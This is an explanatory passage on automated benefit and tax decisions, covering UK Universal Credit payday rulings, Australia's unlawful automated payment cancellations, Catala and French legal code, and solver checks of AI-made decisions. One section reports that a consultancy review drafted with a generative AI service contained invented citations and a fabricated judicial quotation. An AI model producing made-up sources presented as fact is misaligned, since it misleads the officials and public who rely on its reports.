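The word "may" gives officials discretion. Officials told the Social Security Advisory Committee, which examines draft benefit regulations, that staff would at first move the payments by hand after a report identified likely cases. According to the committee's *Minutes of the meeting held on 7 October 2020* (2020), they also conceded that some people might receive less once the wages were separated, as the parent with the £800 maximum would. The new regulation did not apply to earlier periods.

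Appeals could still correct some earlier awards. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)*, a claimant challenged four decisions from 2020 that had set the award at zero because two months' salary fell in one period. A lower tribunal upheld the decisions in August 2021, holding that the Johnson ruling could not help the claimant (Upper Tribunal, 2023). The Upper Tribunal set all four aside as unlawful and ordered the department to decide them again.

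The department estimated that the change would affect fewer than 1 per cent of working claimants. The figure of 85,000 given to the court would be about 2.6 per cent of the working households expected to be on Universal Credit once it was fully introduced. The court noted that the parties had not reached a definite number.

Correcting the payroll data might have been simpler. HMRC's guidance already required employers who paid early to report the contractual payday. If all employers had done so, the problem would have disappeared for people whose contracts named the last day of the month, though perhaps not for those whose contracts named the last working day. The campaign group medConfidential (2020) proposed changing the data feed between HMRC and the department to make the error impossible.

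### What claimants could find out

Johnson applied on 31 August 2017, the day before she started work. If she had waited one day, her assessment periods would have matched the calendar months and each would have contained exactly one payday. Jobcentre staff told her to apply at once. Nobody warned any of the four women that the date might matter.

Claimants could ask an official for a decision if they disputed the information from HMRC. This did not help the four women, because their employers had reported the wages accurately. As with Robodebt, the procedure for correcting data did not change the rule.

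Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG) acted for three of the women. Its research also revealed the missing sum for carers and the overwritten payment statements. Carla Clarke, a CPAG solicitor, told the court in Johnson that the department had a workaround for people whose periods without wages would have exposed them to a limit on total benefits. She did not know how it worked.

### Four-weekly pay and the benefit cap

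The Court of Appeal considered that limit, the *benefit cap*, in *Pantellerisco & Ors v The Secretary of State for Work And Pensions* (2021). The cap does not apply in an assessment period if the person receives at least a month's pay for 16 hours a week at the minimum wage. Sharon Pantellerisco worked exactly 16 hours a week at that wage, then £8.21 an hour, as a carer for her grandmother. Her employer paid her every four weeks.

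```
Weekly pay             16 × 8.21            = 131.36
Monthly threshold      131.36 × 52 ÷ 12     = 569.23
Four-weekly pay        131.36 × 4           = 525.44
Shortfall                                   =  43.79
```

A colleague on the same hours and wage who was paid monthly would have received £569.23 and been exempt from the cap. Pantellerisco fell £43.79 short of the threshold in eleven periods out of twelve, and the cap reduced her award by about £490 each time. She lost roughly £5,400 over a year, more than ten times Johnson's loss. In the twelfth period she received two payments and passed the threshold easily.

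Mr Justice Garnham ruled in her favour in the High Court in July 2020, reasoning that the case for an exception was even stronger than in Johnson. Employers already reported in their payroll returns how often they paid each worker, but the department did not use this information to calculate awards. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in October 2021. Lord Justice Underhill, who had also sat in Johnson, wrote the judgment.

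Underhill saw Johnson's problem as a quirk of bank payments, because her pay followed the monthly cycle around which the government had designed the benefit. Moving one wage by a day or two brought the calculation closer to that design. Pantellerisco's pay followed a different cycle. To help her, the department would have had to count hours instead of earnings, use a different period for the threshold, or count money that her employer had not yet paid her. Carol Krahé, the official responsible for the cap, testified that this last option would be difficult for people with fluctuating pay or several jobs. Underhill found this concern legitimate and left the choice to the government, whose regulations both Houses of Parliament had approved.

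He accepted that the rule seriously affected a substantial number of people, and hoped that the department would find a solution. His ruling therefore did not establish that the rule was fair or could not be improved. The Upper Tribunal had paused at least one other case until this decision. In *Secretary of State for Work & Pensions v SM*, it then set aside a lower tribunal's ruling and dismissed the claimant's original appeal against the department. Pantellerisco eventually found an employer that paid monthly.

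### The case for bright lines

A *bright-line rule* depends on a simple fact and leaves no room for judgement. Underhill argued in both cases that a workable benefit system needs such rules, whether or not it uses computers, and that some people will always fall just on the wrong side of them.

One reason is cost, because automatic calculation saves money that can go to claimants. It also lets an award reflect a change in income within a week of the period's end. A second reason is that fixed rules make awards predictable, since anyone who knows the dates and amounts can work out the deduction without arguing over which month a bonus belongs to. Officials gave the Advisory Committee an example from the pandemic, when self-employed people received grants covering three months in a single payment. They said that if the department had attributed the money to past months, it could have reduced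 or wiped out people's awards. The third reason is equal treatment, because two people with identical circumstances, receipts and dates get the same award whichever official handles their claims.

A formula can be reasonable even if it leaves some people slightly short. CPAG's *R (Caine) v Department for Work and Pensions* summarises a challenge to the formula that converts weekly rent into a monthly amount. The formula assumes 52 rent payments a year, although some years contain 53. The High Court upheld it because it was simple and consistent, its assumption was correct in most years, and the benefit was never meant to cover rent in full.

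These arguments are weaker in Johnson's case. Woods and her sister were under the same rule, but only one of them lost allowances, for a reason unrelated to their work or needs. Only someone who knew how paydays and assessment periods interacted could predict the awards, and the claimants did not know. Rose contrasted this with the minimum age of 18, which also produces hard cases but serves a purpose. The cost argument was weak too, because the department could identify the exceptions from a calendar. It is stronger in Pantellerisco's case, where a general solution would have had to cover many patterns of pay, although a narrower one for steady four-weekly wages might have been manageable.

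Another advantage of fixed rules is that one amendment can correct them for everyone, but only if the agency updates its software when the law changes. Australia's welfare administration failed to do this with its payment cancellations.

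## Payment cancellations in Australia after the law changed

On 8 April 2022, an amendment to Australian social security law let officials choose whether to cancel an unemployed person's benefit. The software that cancelled payments did not allow for that choice, and nobody changed it. Over the next 27 months, the government unlawfully cancelled 964 people's payments, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). Unlike Robodebt's averaging, the software's rule had matched the law when programmers wrote it.

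### Demerits, zones and penalties

Unemployed people on benefits in Australia must complete tasks called *mutual obligations*, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Since July 2018 the government has enforced them through the Targeted Compliance Framework, a penalty system that runs mostly on software. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and the main computer system. Services Australia pays the benefits and decides on penalties. Contractors called *providers* set most people's tasks and report those who miss them.

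Everyone starts in the Green Zone. A person who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit and moves to the Warning Zone. After three demerits, the provider interviews the person to check whether the tasks are suitable. After five, Services Australia makes its own assessment. If it finds the person capable of meeting the requirements, they enter the Penalty Zone, where each further failure costs money:

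| Failure in the Penalty Zone | Penalty |
|---|---|
| First | Loss of one week's payment |
| Second | Loss of two weeks' payment |
| Third | Cancellation, four weeks without payment and a new application |

A person who goes three months without a failure returns to the Green Zone. Someone who reapplies after a cancellation goes back to the start of the Penalty Zone.

For each failure in this zone, a Services Australia officer considers whether the person had a reasonable excuse, such as illness or domestic violence. If the officer accepts the excuse, the payment continues. Otherwise the officer records the failure. On a third failure, the software cancelled the payment at once. An officer therefore made a decision in every case, but only about the excuse.

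A cancellation costs the person about A$1,430 at the lowest rate the Ombudsman gives, A$715.10 a fortnight. Even the higher rate for most single people is below the poverty line for one adult, which researchers estimate at A$978 a fortnight.

### From "must" to "may"

Section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 governs these penalties. The power formally belongs to the Secretary of DEWR, and Services Australia's officers exercise it.

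| | Before 8 April 2022 | From 8 April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Persistent failures and no reasonable excuse | The same |
| Consequence | "the Secretary must, in accordance with that instrument, determine" a penalty | "the Secretary may determine" a penalty |

The "instrument" is a set of detailed rules made under the Act. The word "may" gave officers discretion, so an officer who had rejected someone's excuse now also had to consider whether a penalty was the right response in that person's circumstances. The government's explanatory memorandum to the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day.

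Suppose that someone with two earlier penalties does this after misreading the time, and the officer does not accept the mistake as an excuse. A simplified trace would look like this:

```
Input    zone = penalty    earlier penalties = 2    excuse = no
Step 1   excuse accepted?         no     continue
Step 2   two earlier penalties?   yes    stop
Output   cancel payment
```

A cancellation on 7 April 2022 would produce the same trace as one on 9 April. Only the first would be lawful, because by 9 April the law required an official to decide whether to cancel.

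If DEWR had proved in 2018 that its program met the old section, the proof would still have been valid in 2022, but its specification would no longer have been the law. A careless update to the specification would not have exposed the problem either. Let C(x) mean that the record x shows a third failure with no accepted excuse, and let y be the program's output:

```
Old specification    C(x) ⇒ y = cancel
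New specification    C(x) ⇒ y = cancel or y = continue
```

The unchanged program always cancels, which satisfies both versions of the specification. The new specification is too weak because it lists the permitted results but omits the official's duty to choose between them. A better specification would add a field d for the official's choice and require y = d. The unchanged program would fail this requirement because it never reads d. Even then, a proof would have to assume that the official had considered the person's circumstances before filling in d.

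Under the Act, computers can make decisions that count as the Secretary's own, so automation was not unlawful in itself. The Ombudsman notes in its guidance that the courts have not settled whether an official must exercise every discretion personally, and advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating one. In these cases, neither the officer nor the software exercised the discretion.

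### What each team assumed

DEWR told the Ombudsman that the amendment was meant to "better reflect existing practice and procedures", so it had not planned to change them. Staff sometimes accepted an excuse shortly after a cancellation and restored the payment immediately, and the amendment was supposed to support that practice. But Parliament had enacted a much broader power. According to the government's memorandum, it covered any penalty that was "otherwise not the appropriate response" to a failure.

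DEWR's policy team thought its legal team understood how the automated process worked, and the legal team thought the policy team understood what the amendment would mean in practice. Neither team compared the new wording with the software. DEWR later said the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions", although the decisions were already automated.

Services Australia came closer to finding the problem. In April 2021, after seeing a draft of the bill, it asked for more detail about the removal of the word "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes and that, as DEWR understood it, Services Australia had identified no effects on its own work. Services Australia raised no further concerns and could not show the Ombudsman any record of how it had reached that view. The bill,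 which contained many other measures, went to Parliament a month later.

Before Robodebt, lawyers had identified the legal problem, but officials left it out of the Cabinet paper. With the payment cancellations, Services Australia asked about the right word in the law but accepted an answer about what DEWR intended. Neither agency could determine from that intention whether its process complied with the text.

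### Why the checks missed it

Before each software release, DEWR tested whether the code and workflows matched its *business rules*, the written instructions for what the system should do. The rules still made cancellation automatic, so software that cancelled payments automatically could pass the tests. The Ombudsman could not establish that the tests also compared the system with the Act. In the terms used for Ada Hale's heating supplement, DEWR checked the code against the specification but did not validate the specification against the statute.

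Services Australia had a quality check that covered whether legislation supported a decision. But the check rested on the assumption that the automated step was lawful, so the Ombudsman thought it was unlikely to flag these cancellations.

The Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions recommends that agencies base their tests on the legislation, repeat them whenever they modify a system, and keep monitoring it. Testing only after software changes would not have been enough here, because the software stayed the same when the law changed. An agency can record which section of the law each coded rule implements and review the code whenever that section is amended.

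The 2022 Act required DEWR's Secretary to make a *Digital Protections Framework*, a set of binding rules on natural justice, human rights, transparency, privacy, accessibility and freedom from bias. DEWR drafted one during 2022 and 2023 but postponed it to wait for government-wide rules on automated decisions. Parliament had set no deadline, but the Ombudsman called the delay of more than three years unreasonable because DEWR could have made the framework and revised it later. DEWR consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses in late October.

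### From the first warning to the pause

The error went unnoticed for about 17 months. External lawyers then raised it while advising DEWR on something else.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | External lawyers raise the problem |
| About six weeks later | DEWR formally asks for advice |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft advice |
| 4 July 2024 | DEWR pauses the cancellations without a public announcement |
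| September 2024 | The lawyers finalise their advice |
| 27 November 2024 | DEWR briefs the Ombudsman's office |
| 26 February 2025 | The Secretary tells a Senate committee that 964 people may be affected |

The Ombudsman left open whether DEWR should have stopped cancelling payments in September 2023, when it knew only of a risk. He concluded that by March 2024 it knew enough to act, and that by continuing it had passed the risk to job seekers. The government made 985 of these cancellations in 27 months, or about 36 a month. At A$1,430 each, an earlier pause would have cost little, roughly A$52,000 a month in benefits.

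The amendment also covered the one-week and two-week penalties, but DEWR did not pause those until 6 March 2025. ACOSS, the council of welfare charities, reported that the failures that led to that month's pauses affected more than 10,000 people. The figure of 964 covers only cancellations for persistent failures.

Another provision, section 42AM, lets the government cancel a suspended payment if the person does not re-engage with employment services within four weeks of being told to. The software counted the four weeks from an earlier notice about the missed task, so people had about two days less to re-engage. DEWR paused these cancellations on 24 September 2024, but 45 more people, in addition to the 964, then lost their payments because of errors in its internal processes.

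Official letters were also out of date. In February 2025, seven months after the pause, Services Australia was still warning people that their next failure could end their payment, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025).

### Deloitte's assurance review

DEWR hired Deloitte Australia, part of the consultancy network that also built Tennessee's Medicaid system, to review the software between December 2024 and June 2025. Deloitte examined whether the coded rules could be traced to law and policy. According to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025), the review did not cover Services Australia's systems or staff decisions. The reviewers interviewed staff and studied documents and code, but had limited access to older code and could not check live data.

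Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound. The business rules did not accurately represent the statute or government policy, and DEWR could not trace them to either. They also mixed the framework's rules with instructions that just kept the software running. Deloitte found no evidence that the system had ever contained a function for exercising discretion.

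The system's designers intended a separate rules engine to hold the logic, but programmers later wrote many fixes directly into the code. This left thousands of lines of duplicated, conflicting or needlessly complicated instructions. The software was still deterministic, but working out why it produced a result or what a change would affect had become slow and risky.

Deloitte also re-examined three incidents that DEWR had described as IT defects, which together affected 1,326 people. In two of them, the code worked as its designers intended, but the designers had mistranslated policy into logic in 2018. Deloitte wrote that this made it more confident in the system's technical stability and less confident in the rules. The third began when staff repaired one of the earlier faults and introduced another, which led to wrongful penalties for 73 people.

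The largest of the three, affecting 1,165 people, included an error that kept people in the Penalty Zone too long. Deloitte dated its discovery to July 2023, but the Ombudsman found that DEWR's IT staff had identified it in April 2020. DEWR released the fixes in August and September 2023.

Despite these findings, Deloitte argued against suspending the whole framework. It put the detected error rate below 0.01 per cent, compared with 5 to 6.5 per cent for manual data processing. The calculation appears to divide 1,326 people by about 640,000 cases a month over five years, which gives roughly 0.003 per cent. Most of those cases involved no cancellation, and the 1,326 exclude the 964 people whose payments could not lawfully be cancelled automatically. Every cancellation for persistent failures after April 2022 was an error.

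Deloitte's review contained errors of its own. Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford with a book she had never written. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes other references to work that did not exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. A corrected version of the review, dated 26 September 2025, disclosed that Deloitte had used Azure OpenAI, a generative AI service. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee.

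Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. That is credible for the finding about missing discretion, because the Ombudsman reached the same conclusion from the agencies' own answers and documents. Claims that depend on outside literature, such as the comparison with human error rates, need more caution.

### Compensation and the partial restart

DEWR reviewed each cancellation and decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if an official had exercised the discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025, it had recommended compensation in 651 cases, and 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80, according to the Ombudsman's second report. The average was about A$1,445 each, close to four weeks' benefit. If DEWR applied its test correctly, lawful use of the discretion would have changed the result for about two-thirds of the 964 people.

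Robodebt's averaged debts could be cancelled together because none was supported by enough evidence. An official might lawfully have cancelled some of these payments, however, which gives DEWR a reason to look at cases individually. The Ombudsman still found that approach neither fair nor reasonable. The original decisions were unlawful whatever an official might have chosen, and people who disputed a refusal had to produce evidence about events that, for some, had happened more than three years earlier. DEWR's first letter did not tell them when the cancellation had happened. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025) accepted the recommendations that concerned the department.

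Invitations to a broader compensation process began going out in October 2026. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* lists the decisions covered, including cancellations for refusing or losing work, where officials may not have exercised discretion properly, and cancellations under section 42AM that came too early. A written statement will usually be enough to claim the lost benefit, but people must provide evidence for additional losses above A$250.

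The section 42AM group could be far larger than the first. The Ombudsman cites an analysis in The Guardian that put the number of people with unlawfully cancelled payments above 300,000. DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* argues that many may have lost nothing, because most people who did not re-engage reported having a job three months later. Those reports do not show how many people needed the payment during those three months.

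On 26 October 2026 DEWR resumed cancelling and suspending payments under section 42AM when people refuse work. The Australian Greens' *Employment services “punishment without trial” is back* (2026) had criticised the plan in August. Penalties under section 42AF(2) remain paused. DEWR's Secretary, Simon Duggan, expects them to return in the first quarter of 2027, after the department has put safeguards and human decision-makers in place (*Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*).

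The government has set aside A$44 million for the repairs, largely to pay for those decision-makers, The Point (2026) reports. Officials will have to consider circumstances such as homelessness and family violence before reducing or cancelling a payment, according to DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). About 24 per cent of the 964 people affected had a recorded vulnerability such as homelessness or mental illness. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of the 964, compared with an average of 16 per cent of people using provider services.

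Restoring the discretion will not by itself give officials the facts they need. The Ombudsman's staff observed Services Australia's interviews and found that providers' notes on people's lives were often minimal and generic. The result depended heavily on how well people could speak for themselves to an officer they had never dealt with. Between July and September 2024, 61 per cent of findings that someone could not meet their requirements were based on newly disclosed information. Someone who does not mention being homeless could still lose their payment, even if an official considers everything in the file.

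## Tax and benefit law written as code in France

Australia's employment department could not trace the rules in its software back to the statute. Catala, a programming language from France, is designed to prevent this problem by having programmers write each piece of code directly below the passage of law it implements. Catala and related work on French income tax are some of the best evidence that formal methods can improve how governments apply detailed rules.

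Governments will put such rules into software in any case. In Observatoire IA Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Interview with Denis Merigoux and Liane Huttner on the CATALA project*, Merigoux, one of Catala's designers, explains that the French tax authorities have calculated tax with rule-based programs since the 1980s, and that the funds for family allowances, pensions and unemployment followed. Without a carefully designed legal program, a government would usually rely on an older one that fewer people understand.

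### The British Nationality Act as a logic program

In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Sergot, Sadri and colleagues describe how they translated much of a 1981 law on citizenship into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Each Prolog rule has one conclusion and a list of conditions. A simplified version of the Act's first rule looks like this:

```
x is a citizen   if   x was born in the UK
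                 and  the birth was after the Act took effect
                 and  a parent of x was then a citizen or settled in the UK
```

The program asked the user for facts about a person, worked out whether they were a citizen and explained the answer on request.

The main objection to such programs is *open texture*, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's term for uncertainty about whether a legal word covers a borderline case. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers a car but may or may not cover a child's bicycle. The Nationality Act uses phrases such as "good character" without defining them. Sergot and colleagues had the program return a qualified answer in such cases, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. This is accurate, but someone still has to judge Peter's character. Sergot and colleagues stressed that they had not tried to simulate legal reasoning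 and had chosen the Act partly because no case law yet complicated it.

Catala's designers largely accept this objection and limit the language to areas such as tax and family benefits, where the law mostly describes a calculation. Open texture exists even there, and British judges disagreed about whether earnings "based on" the amounts received could include an adjustment for early paydays. Writing a regulation as code cannot settle such a dispute, but it forces the programmer to choose a reading and write it where a lawyer can find it.

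Sergot and colleagues also had trouble with the Act's rule on abandoned babies. A newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown", so the baby is a citizen by default but may lose that status if someone identifies the parents. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because adding a fact never removes a conclusion.

### General rules and exceptions

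*Default logic* was designed for conclusions that hold unless something defeats them. One of its rules has the form

a : b₁, …, bₙ / c

Statutes often state a general rule first and its exceptions later. Default logic can express this with rules of the form "if a is true and the known facts are consistent with b₁ to bₙ, then c follows." Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) based their programming language, Catala, on a version of this logic in which each exception has a fixed priority over the rule it modifies.

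One example is section 121 of the US tax code, which covers profits from selling a main home. If the seller owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years, up to $250,000 of the profit is tax-free. For a married couple filing together, the limit is $500,000 if either spouse meets the ownership condition, both meet the residence condition, and neither has used the exemption for another sale in the previous two years.

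```
General rule    cap = 250,000
Exception       cap = 500,000    if the couple meets all three conditions
```

Suppose a couple makes a profit of $400,000. If they meet the conditions, the exception replaces the general rule and they owe no tax on the profit. If one spouse moved in only a year before the sale, the exception fails, the cap is $250,000 and the remaining $150,000 is taxable. (Another paragraph covers couples who miss the higher cap, and it gives the same result here.)

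Catala checks the exceptions before the general rule:

| Exceptions that apply | What Catala does |
|---|---|
| None | Uses the general rule, if its own condition holds |
| One | Uses the exception |
| Two or more with no order between them | Stops with an error |

The error is useful when a law is incomplete. If the legislature added a $300,000 cap for sellers over 65 without explaining how it relates to the rule for couples, an older couple would meet both exceptions. In most programming languages, the couple's cap would depend on which test the programmer wrote first, and nobody would be alerted. Catala would stop with an error, but only when someone ran such a case, so the testers would have to think of trying an older couple.

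Catala also changes how lawyers and programmers work together. In French administrations, according to Merigoux and colleagues, lawyers write a specification in ordinary language and programmers turn it into code, often without consulting the statute. The specification tends to be ambiguous, so the programmers spend hours on the phone with the lawyers. With Catala, a lawyer and a programmer go through the law together, paragraph by paragraph. For the first sentence of section 121 alone, they had to settle how many days make two years (730, under a tax regulation) and whether the periods of ownership and residence must overlap (they need not).

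In Ada Hale's case, the file would have shown the sentence about live-in carers with no code beneath it, so a reader could have noticed the gap. The layout would not have revealed that Hale's son had moved out.

### What the Catala proof covers

A *compiler* is a program that translates code from one language into another. Catala's compiler works in several steps, and the most delicate one turns default rules into the ordinary instructions that other languages use. Merigoux and colleagues proved this step correct with F\*, a program for writing and checking proofs. If P is a program with default rules and T is the translation, the main result is:

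If P evaluates to v, then T(P) evaluates to T(v).

The translated program therefore gives the same answer as the original. The proof is about 3,500 lines long and took one person about a month. While writing it, the team found that the theorem they had first planned to prove was false, so they needed a different one.

The proof doesn't cover some features of the language. The compiler uses a separate version of the translation, about 100 lines long, which the team compared with the proved version by eye. The compiler's other steps have no such proof.

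The Catala text is the specification, and people still have to validate it against the statute. *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* (Merigoux, 2022) treats this as an example of a general problem in computing.

Catala relies on lawyers to do this validation by reading the code. Merigoux and colleagues tested this with 18 law students who had never programmed. The students read the code for the first part of section 121, in which the researchers had reversed a comparison sign. After a short question session, seven said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but only two of those seven had found the error.

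Merigoux and colleagues call this result very encouraging after a two-hour introduction. The students were also French and unfamiliar with American tax law. But five people were willing to vouch for faulty code, so a lawyer's reading needs to be backed by worked test cases.

### An error in the family benefits simulator

The team also wrote the whole calculation of French family benefits in Catala. These payments depend on the number of children, household income and place of residence, and the rules are spread over 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. The program was about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law.

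On their test cases, the program agreed with the state's online benefits simulator. The simulator did not cover children in the custody of social services, but its code was public as part of the OpenFisca project. When the researchers read that code, they found that the programmers had overlooked an exception for France's overseas territories, where the income cap on family benefits does not apply to families with one child. The researchers' report led to a correction.

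Merigoux and colleagues describe this as a bug in the official implementation, but it was in software that estimates what people are entitled to, and the finding does not show that anyone received the wrong payment. It is still a real error of the kind that affected Hale, in which the code omits an exception that the statute contains. The researchers found it because they had just encoded that article themselves and could compare their code with the simulator's.

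### Rebuilding the income tax program

The French income tax program is much larger. The tax office wrote its rules in M, a language it had designed in 1990. In 2018 these rules filled 92,000 lines. The office later added 35,000 lines in another language, C, to run the rules several times for one household, for example to show the effect of a reform. It published most of the rules but kept the C code secret for security reasons, so outsiders could not reproduce a tax bill.

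In *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2020), Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko set out to replace this system. They took over a year to work out how M behaves, first by entering invented households into the tax office's online simulator and later by reading the code at its offices. M treats an empty box on the form as "undefined". Adding an undefined value to 5 gives 5, but multiplying 5 by it gives an undefined result. M rounds a positive number by adding 0.50005 and dropping the decimals, so €100.49996 becomes €101, where normal rounding gives €100.

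The new compiler, Mlang, matched the old system on all 476 usable cases that the researchers extracted from the tax office's private tests. The researchers then used a program to generate about 30,000 more valid households, which they reduced to 275 that covered the rules well. The generated cases exposed several bugs in Mlang and tested parts of the calculation that the official tests did not reach.

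Agreement with the old system shows that Mlang reproduces its results, including any that are wrong under the tax code. The mathematical proof covers only a simplified model of M and shows only that every well-formed program ends in a value or an error. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes the eventual goal as proving that the software implements the tax laws correctly, which would first require someone to state those laws formally. The most immediate benefit is openness, because replacing the secret C code would let outsiders check a tax bill, simulate a reform or compare the rules with the statute.

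### Programmers' choices in housing benefits

More than 5.5 million people in France receive housing benefits, at a cost of about €18 billion a year. Successive reforms have left six calculation methods and four formulas. In *Règles, calcul et politique*, Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022) wanted to compare the software of CNAF, the national family benefits agency, with the law. CNAF had published the code of its older system, but in a form they found unreadable, and had not published the code of a newer one.

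They therefore rewrote the calculation in Catala from 106 pages of laws and regulations. This produced 7,000 lines of code and took 50 hours of pair programming, plus 120 hours of legal research and other work. They also interviewed ten officials from the ministries that write the rules and supervise CNAF.

The rules for calculating a benefit do not always settle which questions a form should ask, so CNAF's programmers had to decide. The researchers could see some of these decisions in the forms. One form asked for a child's date of conception, which is medical information, probably because it made the calculation easier. Another choice simplified family situations in a way that could confuse claimants. In a borderline case between two types of housing benefit, the software favoured the claimant, possibly without anyone having noticed. *Rules, Computation and Politics*, an article on the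 same study, classifies such choices as imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization".

These choices may all be lawful, but each affects what people must disclose or what they receive, and no legislature or minister seems to have considered them.

The published law contained mistakes too. One ministerial order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47, and an order was missing a table of figures. The ministry corrected both in July 2022 after learning of them. A program proved to match the printed text would have used a figure almost eight times the correct one. The study found that correcting such mistakes is a normal part of the work, so a programmer who departs from the text may be fixing an error in it.

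The interviews showed that engineers, not lawyers, write the housing ministry's regulations on the calculation. If CNAF reports that it cannot program a rule, the ministry rewrites the rule. The supervising ministries have no usable access to CNAF's code and lack the expertise to inspect or reproduce it. CNAF chooses the improvement targets that the ministries set for it.

The researchers used their Catala code to build a simulator that explains each step of a calculation and links it to the relevant law. It would let the ministries check CNAF's results themselves. This could improve accountability more than the compiler proof does, because the ministries have authority over CNAF but currently depend on it to tell them what is technically possible.

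It is uncertain how far French state bodies rely on any of these tools in 2026. Merigoux and colleagues reported that the tax office had formally approved the move to Mlang, and they expected Mlang to process every income tax return within a few years. In October 2022, they were still offering to transfer the technology for housing benefits to CNAF.

### Auditing a benefits website from outside

Coding the rules a second time can also expose errors when an agency keeps its own code secret. In *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology* (2020), Escher and Banovic tested "Do I Qualify?", a Pennsylvania state website that tells people whether they are likely to be eligible for five kinds of benefit. The state had refused to give them the source code. Their audit had four steps:

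1. They generated 68,983 realistic households, mostly from census data, and estimated missing details such as savings with statistical models.
2. A script entered each household into the website and recorded the answers.
3. A researcher with degrees in law and computer science wrote the eligibility rules as a separate program, working from statutes and policy manuals.
4. They compared the two sets of answers and looked for patterns in the differences.

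For three of the benefits, they could compare the number of households that each program found eligible:

| Benefit | Website | Re-coded rules |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised child care | 0 | 3,198 to 4,641 |
| Food assistance | 21,071 | 21,568 to 26,945 |
| Free or cheaper school meals | 4,230 | 3,310 |

The ranges reflect stricter and looser versions of the rules, since the website did not collect all the information needed to apply the law. Even under the strictest version, the website wrongly rejected every family that qualified for child care. The researchers entered ten of these families by hand to rule out an error in their script, and got the same results.

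The food assistance error affected at least 497 households. In one, two parents together earned $39,000 and their 16-year-old son earned $5,000. The income limit was $41,200, and the law excludes the earnings of a schoolchild living with a parent. The website refused the family, but approved it when a researcher changed the son's income to zero. The pattern of errors indicated which rule the programmers had missed. For school meals, most errors were approvals of ineligible families. The website approved a family of five with an income of $828,500, when the limit was $55,815.

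This method tests the specification as well as the code, because the second program is based on the law rather than the agency's instructions. It could have exposed invented conditions like Colorado's. But it cannot catch a mistake that both programs share. Pennsylvania's manual on cash assistance still described a programme that the legislature had ended on 1 August 2019. If both sets of programmers had relied on the manual, their programs would have given the same wrong answers.

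The sample may also contain no household that triggers a rare exception. If a share s of all households would trigger it, the chance that a random sample of n households includes none of them is (1 − s)ⁿ. With 68,983 households, an exception that affects one household in 10,000 would almost certainly appear, but one that affects one in 100,000 would be missing about half the time. If the code were available, a solver could search directly for a household on which the two programs disagree.

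The website only gave advice, and people could still apply after a discouraging answer. Escher and Banovic did not measure how many people gave up. The agency would have had trouble finding out too, because such tools issue no official decision and leave no record.

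## Checking AI-made decisions with a logic solver

Catala's designers rely on a lawyer and a programmer to turn a law into code together. Language models can now draft such code from a policy manual and turn a letter or a chatbot's answer into logical statements. Researchers and companies have combined these abilities with a solver to check whether a decision or an answer agrees with a written policy. The proof covers only the solver's check, not the translations before it.

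### Two translations and one proof

The design has three steps:

1. A language model translates the policy into logical rules, usually once. People may then review them.
2. A language model translates each case, explanation or answer into facts and claims, using the same vocabulary as the rules.
3. The solver determines whether the rules, facts and claims can all be true together. If they cannot, it can list a small set of rules involved in the conflict.

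Suppose a chatbot tells Ada Hale that she cannot have the heating supplement because two people live at her flat:

```
Rule     residents other than 1 ⇒ no supplement
Fact     residents = 2
Claim    no supplement
Result   consistent
```

The result is correct for these three lines. It would be the same if the first translation had dropped the sentence about carers, or if the second had counted a carer as a resident.

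| Part of the check | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Policy into rules | An estimate, based on tests and human review |
| Case into facts | An estimate, for example from agreement between several models |
| Truth of the facts | Evidence from outside the system |
| The solver's verdict | A proof about the rules and facts it received |

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service of this kind called Automated Reasoning checks. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* warns that the translation "may contain errors" and says the solver's step is sound if the translation is correct.

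"Consistent" can also be a weak result. In an example from the same documentation, full-time employees with more than 12 months' service are eligible for parental leave. For someone with 18 months, eligibility follows from the rule. For someone with 10 months, the rule settles nothing, so both "eligible" and "not eligible" are consistent with it. AWS therefore distinguishes four main results, where M stands for the policy's rules, P for the facts and C for the claim:

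| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | M and P together imply C |
| Invalid | M and P together imply that C is false |
| Satisfiable | M and P imply neither |
| Impossible | M rules out P |

### California's food benefit notices

In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) applied this design to CalFresh, California's version of the federal food assistance programme. When a county ends someone's benefit, it must send a notice explaining the legal basis. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla checked whether the explanation was consistent with the regulations, regardless of whether a person or a computer had made the decision.

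Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla first built a legal vocabulary from the regulations, with terms such as GrossIncome, HouseholdSize and Applicant_Eligible, and linked each term to a citation. OpenAI's o1, a language model from 2024, then translated each provision into a rule. One of them was:

gross income > limit for the household size ⇒ not eligible

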